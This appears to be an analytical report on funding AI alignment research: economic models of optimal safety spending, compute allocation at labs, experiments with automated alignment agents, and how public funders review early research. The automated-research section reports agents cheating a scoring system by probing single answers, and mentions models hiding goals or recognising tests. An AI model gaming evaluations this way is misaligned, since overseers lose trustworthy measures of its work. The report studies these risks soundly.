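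The best share also depends on how much value the chips would produce in other uses. If each dollar moved into alignment would have produced three dollars of value elsewhere, the best share at *k* = 10 falls from 62% to 51% for the larger loss, and from 16% to 5% for the smaller one. The case for alignment spending is therefore much weaker for a lab that has unserved customers and ignores harm to outsiders.

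All these numbers are illustrative. Real research may achieve nothing for years and then remove much of the risk at once, which a smooth curve can't represent. The example also assumes that one lab controls the whole risk, although a rival could cause the catastrophe instead.

### What society should spend

Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, starting with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19.

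In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Someone will develop advanced AI regardless, and after about ten years it may kill everyone. Spending lowers the risk along a curve like the one above, except that some risk remains however much people spend. The best amount to spend is the point where another dollar of consumption is worth the same as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

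Jones's main calculation makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- People place no value on future generations.

By this estimate, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is high because, even at the end of the ten years, people's remaining lives would be worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 0.5% risk is therefore worth 60% of a year's GDP.

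| Change to the main calculation | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

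The best amount to spend rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective, as in the worked example. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, society should spend less and would still end up safer.

The best amount to spend can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main calculation buys about three dollars' worth of expected life. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and society should spend nothing. Jones ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

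That average combines runs in which spending works with runs in which it would be wasted, so it is not a recommendation for someone who has to choose before knowing which assumptions are true. The proportion of zeros depends on the range of risks considered. When Jones allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the zeros fell to 13% of runs and the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

The most important input, how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, is a guess. Jones doesn't specify what the money would buy, and the dangers in the model include engineered viruses as well as AI that escapes control, so alignment research would be only part of the spending. Jones acknowledged in an article by Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number.

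A lab also can't apply Jones's percentages to its own budget, because they are shares of GDP. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about four times Anthropic's annual operating expenses at the third-quarter rate. The model is a strong argument that society spends too little if research works at all, but it doesn't show how one company should divide its chips.

### Which chips to move

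What a single lab gives up to do more safety research depends on whether it takes the chips from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, preprint, November 2026) compares the two sources.

#### The starting point

The lab starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. As in Gan's model of racing labs, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to build its final, superhuman model, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 18 months and the 75% both come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

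A regulator then tries to reduce the risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No stage of AI progress can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Half of the learning, such as what the lab gains from studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

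#### The effect of more safety compute

If the regulator takes chips only from customers and keeps the split constant, safety's share can rise to 14.8% while customers' share falls to 35.2%. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 58%. Varying the split over time lowers that chance to 51% with the same loss of services. Under this plan, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety, and that share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

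Early safety work helps more than later work because its results protect against more of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less from it, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. Gan assumes that early findings stay fully useful for stronger models, and this assumption favours doing safety work early.

#### The 63.5% threshold

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays the final model by about three days. The delay gives safety research more time, so each unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for the chips used in capability research, which the lab can give them once it has built its final model and no longer needs that research.

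How much the wait matters depends on how many of the chips customers could use:

- If customers could use all of them, their share would jump to 95% at the end, so delay is expensive. Taking compute from customers now removes about a third more risk for each unit of service lost.
- If customers could use none of them, their share would stay at 45%, so delay costs little. Capability research is then the cheaper source, also by about a third.
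- The two sources cost the same if customers would end up with 63.5% of the compute.

So the chips should come from capability research if customers' eventual share would be below 63.5%, and from customers if it would be above. The choice makes little difference to the 51% result. Even when customers could use none of the freed chips, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. The choice matters much more when customers can lose more services, because each additional chip taken from them does more harm than the one before.

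#### Assumptions that reverse the answer

In Gan's starting case, customers' eventual share must be between 45% and 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, capability research is always the cheaper source, and if it is below 45%, customers always are.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed value | New threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | 65% | 97% | Capability research |
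| | | 35% | 47% | Customers |
| Speed of research after halving its compute | 71% of full speed | 81% | 98% | Capability research |
| | | 50% | 41% | Customers |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Nine-tenths | 116% | Capability research |
| Productivity of safety research | Fitted to the scenario | One-tenth of that | 38% | Customers |
| Services customers can lose | 11.5% | 34.5% | 107% | Capability research |

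In the second row, customers start with 60% of the compute, which is above the 47% threshold, so capability research is still not the better source. The length of the race to the final model has little effect on the threshold, which stays between about 60% and 64% for races of 9 to 36 months.

The first assumption is the easiest to compare with a real lab. Gan finds that capability research is always the cheaper source for extra safety work once it uses more than 64% of the compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund that work by slowing capability research.

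This conclusion is fragile, because the 73% includes free users and safety work, and Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64%. Subtracting up to 7% for free users and about 4% for safety, based on Anthropic's July estimate, leaves roughly 62%, which is just low enough that the answer depends on how many freed chips customers could use.

#### What the risk figures mean

The fall from 75% to 51% is based on assumed risks, not measurements of real research. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. With an initial risk of 25%, the same plan lowers the risk to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold doesn't change.

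Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes its final AI model. If the danger continued at its final level and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% with 14.5% of compute devoted to safety. The model is therefore better for comparing ways to fund safety than for predicting how safe the world would be.

It also doesn't identify a best share. The 14.8% is the share safety can get if customers lose at most 11.5% of their services, a limit Gan chose. If the limit is 34.5%, safety's share rises to about 31% and the risk falls to 41%. If it is 69.1%, the share is about 46% and the risk is 31%. The first 10 points of extra safety compute cut the risk by 17 points, while the last 15 cut it by only 10.

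To decide where to stop, the regulator would need to put a price on the catastrophe, as the worked example does. With risks this high, almost any price would justify more safety work. Even if the share were 46% and a catastrophe cost only 10 annual budgets, another dollar of safety research would prevent more than five dollars of expected loss.

### The one-third proposal

The best-known specific figure is at least one third of AI R&D funding. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, and the journal Science published the paper in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton are two of the most prominent researchers in deep learning, the method behind current AI. According to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), the proposal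 applies to both companies and governments, and the money would go to ensuring the safe and ethical use of AI.

That purpose is wider than alignment research. A company could count work on biased hiring software towards the third and still spend very little on studying whether its models hide their goals.

The case for one third, as VentureBeat reported, is that safety funding should be comparable to funding for AI capabilities. The Logic noted that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would give safety half of the combined total. Comparable funding is a sensible demand if safety is about as important as capabilities and has had far less attention. But it isn't an estimate of what an additional dollar would achieve, and equally important goals can need very different amounts of money.

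The worked example gives the proposal some support. If the budget is R&D spending, the initial risk is 5% and the loss is 1,000 budgets, the best share is at least one third for any value of *k* between about 0.02 and 21, a thousandfold range. Someone who counts the harm to everyone could therefore reasonably favour at least a third, even with little idea how productive alignment research is.

If the loss is 10 times the lab's budget, the best alignment share never exceeds 18%, no matter how productive alignment research is. A lab that counts only its own losses would then always consider one third too much. The disagreement over the proposal may therefore be more about whose losses count than about how well alignment research works.

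### Comparing the published figures

Several other percentages in this debate are shares of different totals, so the table converts them, where possible, into shares of all the compute Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026. It counts all compute not used by paying or free customers as R&D, which makes R&D 66% of the total, and treats a share of money as an equal share of compute.

| Source | Figure | Share of what? | Share of all Anthropic's compute | Basis for the figure |
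|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Hinton's earlier position | Up to 50% | Safety and capability funding combined | Up to 33% | Equal funding |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | All of a lab's compute | 25% | An example of a legal minimum |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% | AI R&D budgets | At least 22% | Comparable funding |
| Gan | 14.8% | All of a lab's compute | 15% | The most that customers can fund within a chosen limit |
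| Anthropic | About 6% | R&D compute in one week of July 2026 | 4% | An estimate of actual use |
| OpenAI | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, to be used over four years | Not comparable | A pledge |
| Jones | 15.8% | GDP, each year for ten years | Not comparable | The value of the lives at risk |

Jones's 15.8% is a share of a country's GDP, while Gan's 14.8% is a share of one company's chips. The figures are close by coincidence, so they aren't independent support for a share of about 15%. Only Jones reaches a figure by weighing the next dollar spent against the harm it would prevent.

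Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its compute is well below every proposal that can be converted to a comparable figure. Anthropic would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach one third of R&D. A broader definition of safety work would narrow the gap.

### The case against a fixed share

The main argument against fixing a share is that the best share changes with the evidence. In the worked example, a discovery that raised *k* from 10 to 100 would cut the best share from 62% to 9%. A sign that models had begun to hide their goals would raise *p*₀ and therefore the best share. A lab committed to one third would have the wrong share in both cases.

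In Gan's model, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides four times as much safety compute after a year. If alignment researchers need a fixed set of experiments, the lab could lower their share as it grows and still run them all. But the share shouldn't fall if stronger models need proportionally larger experiments. Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, fits the second case.

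In a related argument, the AI Futures Project argues that limiting capability research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment research. The group proposes fixed shares as an early step but would prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government setting a maximum.

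A limit on risk would give a lab a reason to take precautions that a compute share doesn't reward. The lab might withdraw a model caught trying to influence its successor's goals, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. Both steps could reduce the danger considerably without requiring more safety compute.

Fixed shares have advantages when nobody can estimate risk reliably. An auditor can more easily check how a company used its chips than whether its chance of causing a catastrophe that month was 1% or 3%. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

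Uncertainty about how well safety research works may also matter less for setting a fixed share than it seems. Gan tested 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research, including its productivity and whether the danger continues. In the ten where safety work didn't also speed up capability research, a constant split chosen in advance kept the risk within 0.3 percentage points of the level under the best constant split for that version. Keeping the split constant made a larger difference. In the main scenario, the best constant split funded by customers left the risk almost 7 points higher than one that changed over time.

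The hardest problem for a system based only on risk limits is getting labs to do long-term research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such limits would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low and might not encourage alignment research that takes years. A lab could stay under a monthly limit by watching its current models closely and delaying stronger ones, without paying for the research that would make the stronger ones safe.

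## What additional alignment money buys, and when to spend it

The worked example above used a single number, *k*, for how much risk alignment research removes. In practice, the amount depends partly on absorptive capacity, or how much new money a research field can use well at a given time. A lab can double its alignment team's chips within weeks by taking them from other teams, but finding twice as many experienced alignment researchers could take years.

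Suppose a team's output is

*P*^0.6 × *C*^0.4

where *P* is the number of researchers and *C* is their compute. Doubling both doubles the output. Now suppose that the lab doubles its spending on each but has to raise everyone's pay by 40% to attract recruits. It gets twice the compute but only 43% more researchers, and output rises by 63%. If it can't hire anyone, doubling the compute alone raises output by 32%. The exponents are invented, and the example generously assumes that the recruits are as good as the existing team.

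### What holds alignment research back

Researchers' statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly point to a shortage of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers". They have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and time spent on well-defined problems leaves less for the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgement.

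Senior people are the scarcest. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few people who could supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money to hire look for recruits who need almost no guidance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 alone. If each supervisor could take on four of them, the group would need at least 500 supervisors.

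This evidence is fairly weak. MATS gathered impressions rather than statistics, and an organisation that trains researchers has some incentive to find a shortage of them. The review also relies partly on MATS's interviews. Still, Wen and colleagues published their complaint on the blog of a well-funded lab, which makes it more believable that money isn't the main limit there.

Money is the limit in some places. A few of the larger organisations in MATS's interviews could clearly have supervised more researchers, but internal limits on headcount stopped them. A lab in that position would get more research from a bigger alignment budget almost immediately. Outside the labs, only a few dozen people worldwide assess grant proposals in AI safety, a number *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes as too small, so a donor's money may have to wait for someone to decide where it should go.

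Compute seems to matter less for much of this work. When Anthropic published its 6% figure, it cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, Infobae reported. The caveat helps Anthropic justify a low number, but it is probably true of research on small models, where an experiment can take less than an hour on one chip. Testing whether the result holds for a frontier model takes far more compute.

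MATS's interviewees distinguished between researching a safety method and putting it into a commercial model, where it has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't buy the access needed to study the second step, so only the labs can do it, and they usually give the job to engineers who already know their systems. More money for a university group wouldn't help much if its methods kept failing at this step.

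### Nine agents on one problem

If AI can do some of the researchers' work, a lab could use chips to make up for the shortage of people. Wen and colleagues tested this with nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, in an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, or how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may one day face the same problem with models that know more than they do. In the main test, a small model labelled which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn from those labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

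(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

For example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others on a forum. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. By the lower estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety work uses $14 million of compute a week. That would pay for nearly 800 experiments of this size, so cost would hardly limit such research at a large lab.

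The human result was easy to beat, though, because the two researchers were tuning four methods from earlier papers rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them pick methods that happened to suit the test. Some found ways to cheat, such as changing the answer to a single question and seeing whether the score went up, which told them the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

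In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people also helped the agents by giving each a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other problems. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding result worse. Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains its commercial models. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

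According to Anthropic's summary, this production trial used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues' more detailed account says the method was one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so they seem not to have tried the 97% method in production. They also suspect they applied the idea badly, because they had the model choose between answers without reasoning first. The experiment gives no evidence that automated research can improve production models, though one failed trial is only weak evidence that it can't.

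### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time by retraining a small, openly available model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly harmed its general abilities.

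According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the chips for its experiments, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

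The comparison is biased towards the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores usually overestimates true performance. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They add that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

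A second test is more relevant to how a lab should use its senior staff. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, a lab would gain little from having experienced researchers supply the first idea, so it could move them to work that agents can't yet do.

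Chen and colleagues tried a production model again, this time having Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much more encouraging than the April trial, but the agent was trying to improve the model's results on an audit of the same ten failures used to calculate the 65%, so the score doesn't show how the model would behave outside them. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment before the agent started.

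### Research that is hard to score

In both experiments, people chose the problems, built the tests and decided what counted as cheating. For the April experiment, Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate, because progress had a single objective measure. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the agents' methods didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

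*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why some alignment research may never have such a score. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People must then judge what this evidence implies about the powerful model, and they may be consistently wrong. Agents trained to produce work that people approve of would tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice, even without trying to deceive anyone.

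Extra money could make this worse by paying for many studies with the same flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a model's hidden goal. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the model can recognise all three as tests, they may all fail together, which would leave the chance of missing the goal at 10%. A lab that assumed independence would then underestimate that chance a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research is especially prone to this, since the agents have the same training and can produce more studies than anyone could check for common assumptions.

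Human judgement also limits how much agents can speed up research. A project might take 100 hours of researchers' time, 60 to run experiments and 40 to choose the question and interpret the results. If agents ran all the experiments, the project would still need 40 hours, so the same staff could finish two and a half times as many projects. Buying more agents after that would not increase the number further until agents could do some of the judging.

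AI models may be getting closer to matching human researchers' judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the goal, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

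For now, automation may even make senior people scarcer. MATS's interviewees said experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed generated code that juniors often accept. Organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge which research was worth doing. A lab that stopped hiring juniors for this reason would save money at first but later have fewer people with the experience to supervise agents.

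### Spending now or later

One reason to spend now is that knowledge accumulates. A finding this year can improve next year's experiments, and in Gan's model early safety work reduces the danger at every later stage. Expertise also takes time to build, and a large budget in the last six months before a dangerous model won't produce a researcher with five years' experience. Labs also need some alignment research before they can safely automate the rest. In the kind of plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps check the next, so the first must not be pursuing a hidden goal.

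One argument for waiting is that alignment research is quickly getting cheaper. An agent that costs a few dollars an hour can already do some work that would otherwise require an experienced researcher. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, automated researchers could do a huge amount to test and improve methods of evaluating AI. Waiting may also make the problems clearer. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Methods developed on small models may fail on large ones, so a lab that spends early could solve a problem that its later models don't have.

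But stronger models also speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas because each required only 30 minutes of training. More serious failures might appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers. Cheaper alignment research would help a lab less if the lab also had less time to do it.

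Suppose a lab has $10 million for alignment research and expects to train a dangerous model in three years. It can spend the money now or wait two years. The table compares these two options for research that benchmarks can score, such as reducing a known kind of deception, and for research that needs expert judgement, such as deciding whether a test would reveal a hidden goal. All the numbers are invented.

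| | Research that benchmarks can score | Research that needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a project now | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Projects the lab can do now | 100 | 100 |
| Share still relevant in two years | 50% | 80% |
| Added value from later work that builds on them | 25% | 25% |
| **Value of spending now, in projects** | **62.5** | **100** |
| Part of the cost that AI cuts by 90% | 90% | 20% |
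| Cost of a project in two years | $19,000 | $82,000 |
| Projects the lab could afford in two years | 526 | 122 |
| Projects it could supervise in the year left | At least 526 | 60 |
| **Value of waiting, in projects** | **526** | **60** |

For research that benchmarks can score, a lab gets more than eight times as much from its money by waiting as by spending it now. The lab might misjudge the timing and have to train the dangerous model before it spends the money, but spending now would be better only if the chance of that were above roughly 88%.

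For research that needs expert judgement, spending now is better, but only because the lab will be short of supervisors. In two years, it could afford 122 projects but would have the staff to supervise only 60, leaving about half the money unspent. If it could supervise more than 100, waiting would be better. The lab therefore has a reason to train supervisors now, even if it plans to do most of the research later.

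The large advantage of waiting shown in the other column also depends on earlier work, because agents can only improve a model's scores on benchmarks that already exist, and building good ones takes expert judgement. A lab that postponed everything could have cheap agents in two years but no reliable benchmarks for them to work on.

Even a lab that sensibly waits to spend more on alignment has to make some decisions early. Anthropic buys most of its chip capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. To greatly expand automated alignment research in late 2028, it would have to order most of the extra chips by the middle of 2027, or else divert them from customers and capability research in 2028.

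## How public funders review research that has no product yet

A lab that orders chips in 2027 for alignment research in 2028 has to decide how much that research deserves before seeing any results. Public funders make similar decisions every year, usually by combining several of the methods in the table.

| Method | What reviewers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets by time horizon | A record of how close each project is to practical use | A separate total for early research |
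| Questions before funding | A written case for a new programme | A decision to fund it, with tests it must pass |
| Expert review | Proposals or recent results, and a panel of specialists | A judgement of how good and useful the research is |
| Scored portfolios | Estimates of each project's value, cost and chance of success | A ranking, or a set of projects to fund together |
| Active management | Regular reports of progress against milestones | A decision to continue, change or stop each project |

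It is hard to tell how well any of these review methods work, because a funder rarely learns what the rejected projects would have achieved, and the benefits of the funded ones may take decades to appear.

### Budgets by time horizon

The US Department of Defense sorts its research, development and testing budget into eight categories (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The infrared camera in the table is an invented example.

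| Code | Category | Work on an infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Studying how a crystal responds to infrared light |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Finding out whether the crystal could detect vehicles at night |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Building a trial detector and testing it in the field |
| 6.4 | Component development and prototypes | Testing a prototype camera in realistic operating conditions |
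| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering the camera for production |
| 6.6 | Management support | Maintaining the test range |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Improving a camera that soldiers already use |
| 6.8 | Software pilot programmes | Updating the image-processing software |

The Department calls the first three categories "science and technology". They received $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13% of the main research and development account. Upgrades to systems already in use or approved for full production (6.7) received $51.8 billion, or 37%.

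The categories show how much goes to early research, but they don't set the amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Science and Technology Funding* explains that Congress and the Department decide on individual programmes, and that the total for each category is the sum of those decisions. Early research is easy to cut when money is short, because the cuts do little visible harm for years.

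The categories also record how mature a technology is, not how ambitious the project is. Projects to make a battery last 2% longer and to replace batteries could both be applied research. GAO found in 2017 that, as a result, the Department couldn't tell how much of its early research was aimed at breakthroughs.

#### The 3% target

Defence experts have long recommended spending about 3% of the defence budget on science and technology, a figure that comes from industry. In 1998, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, noted that high-tech companies typically spent about 3.4% of their revenue on research, not counting development. The same share of the defence budget would have been $8.4 billion, about $1 billion more than the Department was spending.

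The Defense Department's 2001 strategy review called for spending 3% of the department's budget on science and technology. The Defense Science Board repeated the recommendation in a report covered by AIP's *Defense Science Board Recommends 3% of DOD Budget for S&T* (2002), but by then a senior Pentagon official had questioned using a percentage at all.

The comparison with industry is loose. A company's revenue roughly measures how much its customers buy, while a defence budget also covers soldiers' pay and fuel. If research funding were a fixed percentage of the defence budget, a war that raised those costs would also increase research spending, even if it created no new opportunities for research.

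Congress has in some years met the target of spending 3% of the defence budget on science and technology. For fiscal year 2003 it appropriated 3.2%, according to AIP. But NDIA, an American defence industry association, reports that the Department hasn't requested 3% in this century and that Congress hasn't appropriated it since fiscal year 2005. In 2025 the share was 2.5%, so reaching 3% would have taken roughly another $3.8 billion.

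The Defense Science Board also suggested a different measure, science and technology as a share of all defence research and development. It put the equivalent share in industries such as pharmaceuticals at about 24%. The two measures have recently moved in opposite directions:

| Fiscal year | Share of the defence budget | Share of defence research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About 3% | 21% |
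| 2011 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 13% |

Between 2011 and 2025, spending on early research grew faster than the defence budget but more slowly than spending on later development, so an official could truthfully describe it as a recovery or a decline, depending on the comparison.

Congress came closer to meeting a target for growth. In a non-binding provision for fiscal year 1999, it said that defence science and technology funding should rise by at least 2% a year above inflation from 2000 to 2008. The Congressional Research Service found that funding largely met this target, falling somewhat short only in 2007 and 2008. Defence spending was rising quickly in those years, so the target may have had little effect. Still, unlike a target set as a share of the budget, a growth target can't be missed just because the rest of the budget grows. NDIA's research institute has suggested that steady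 funding may matter more than reaching 3% of the defence budget.

### DARPA's eight questions

A budget for early research doesn't determine which projects deserve the money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department's agency for high-risk research, assesses every proposed programme with a set of questions that it calls the *Heilmeier Catechism*. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote them. Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* gives the full set, which in paraphrase asks:

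1. What is the goal, in words without jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why might it work?
4. Who would benefit, and how much would success matter?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams" will test the programme halfway through and at the end?

The last question does the most to make up for the lack of a product. Suppose a programme aims to let vehicles navigate without satellite signals. Its proposers might agree that by the end of the second year, a device on a laboratory bench must track its position to within ten metres for an hour, and that by the end of the fourth, a device on a moving truck must do so for a day. Because they choose these tests before anyone knows the results, they can't later redefine success to fit what they achieved.

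A programme manager answers the questions, and DARPA's director decides whether to fund the programme. The director doesn't need to show that a branch of the military has asked for the technology. ARPA-H, the American health research agency, uses a version of these questions (ARPA-H, 2024).

DARPA's questions improve a proposal mainly by exposing what the applicants haven't thought through. They don't produce a score, so they are little help in choosing between two programmes with good answers. They also favour research with a goal that someone can describe. A scientist studying an unexplained result may have no honest answer to the questions about cost, time and final tests. DARPA's record isn't strong evidence that the questions work, because the agency also differs from other funders in how much freedom it gives its director and how much risk it tolerates.

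### Expert review

Research without a describable end point usually goes to a panel of specialists. Congress passed a law in 1993 that required federal agencies to set goals and report their results every year, which made little sense for basic research. The US National Academies responded in *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999). They recommended that agencies judge basic research by expert review of three things:

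- **Quality:** how good the work is compared with other research in the field.
- **Relevance:** whether the subject matters to the agency's mission.
- **Leadership:** whether the research is at the forefront by international standards.

For applied research, they thought agencies could also measure progress towards a practical result.

The George W. Bush administration adopted similar tests, known as the R&D investment criteria, to help decide programmes' budgets. It kept relevance and quality but replaced leadership with performance. Managers had to show that a programme had a plan and was meeting its milestones. The performance test suits a programme to build a better fuel cell, but it can penalise a laboratory that abandons its plan because it has found something more interesting.

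Reviewers can partly predict which research projects will be productive. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded over nearly three decades. Projects with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. This was true even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were responding to more than applicants' reputations.

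Li and Agha could study only funded projects, so their results don't show whether the NIH rejected better ones. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores poorly predicted which of the highly rated proposals would be most productive. A panel may be able to reject weak proposals and still be close to guessing when it chooses among strong ones, as a funder with little money must. Citations and patents also leave out research whose importance emerges much later.

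Expert reviewers usually judge one proposal at a time. If ten panels each approve the best project they see, the funder may end up with ten versions of the same idea.

### Scored portfolios

PortMan, a method from the research organisation RAND, is meant to compare projects on a common scale. Silberglitt, Sherry and colleagues applied it for the US Navy in *Portfolio Analysis and Management for Naval Research and Development* (2004). For each project, experts estimate the value of the capability it could lead to, how far its performance could meet the required level, and its chance of reaching use. Multiplying these estimates gives the project's expected value, which managers can compare with its cost.

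The scores below are invented.

| Project | Value of the capability (out of 10) | Performance potential | Chance of reaching use | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quieter pump for submarines | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.16 |
| A more sensitive sonar | 9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.62 |
| A new principle for storing energy | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

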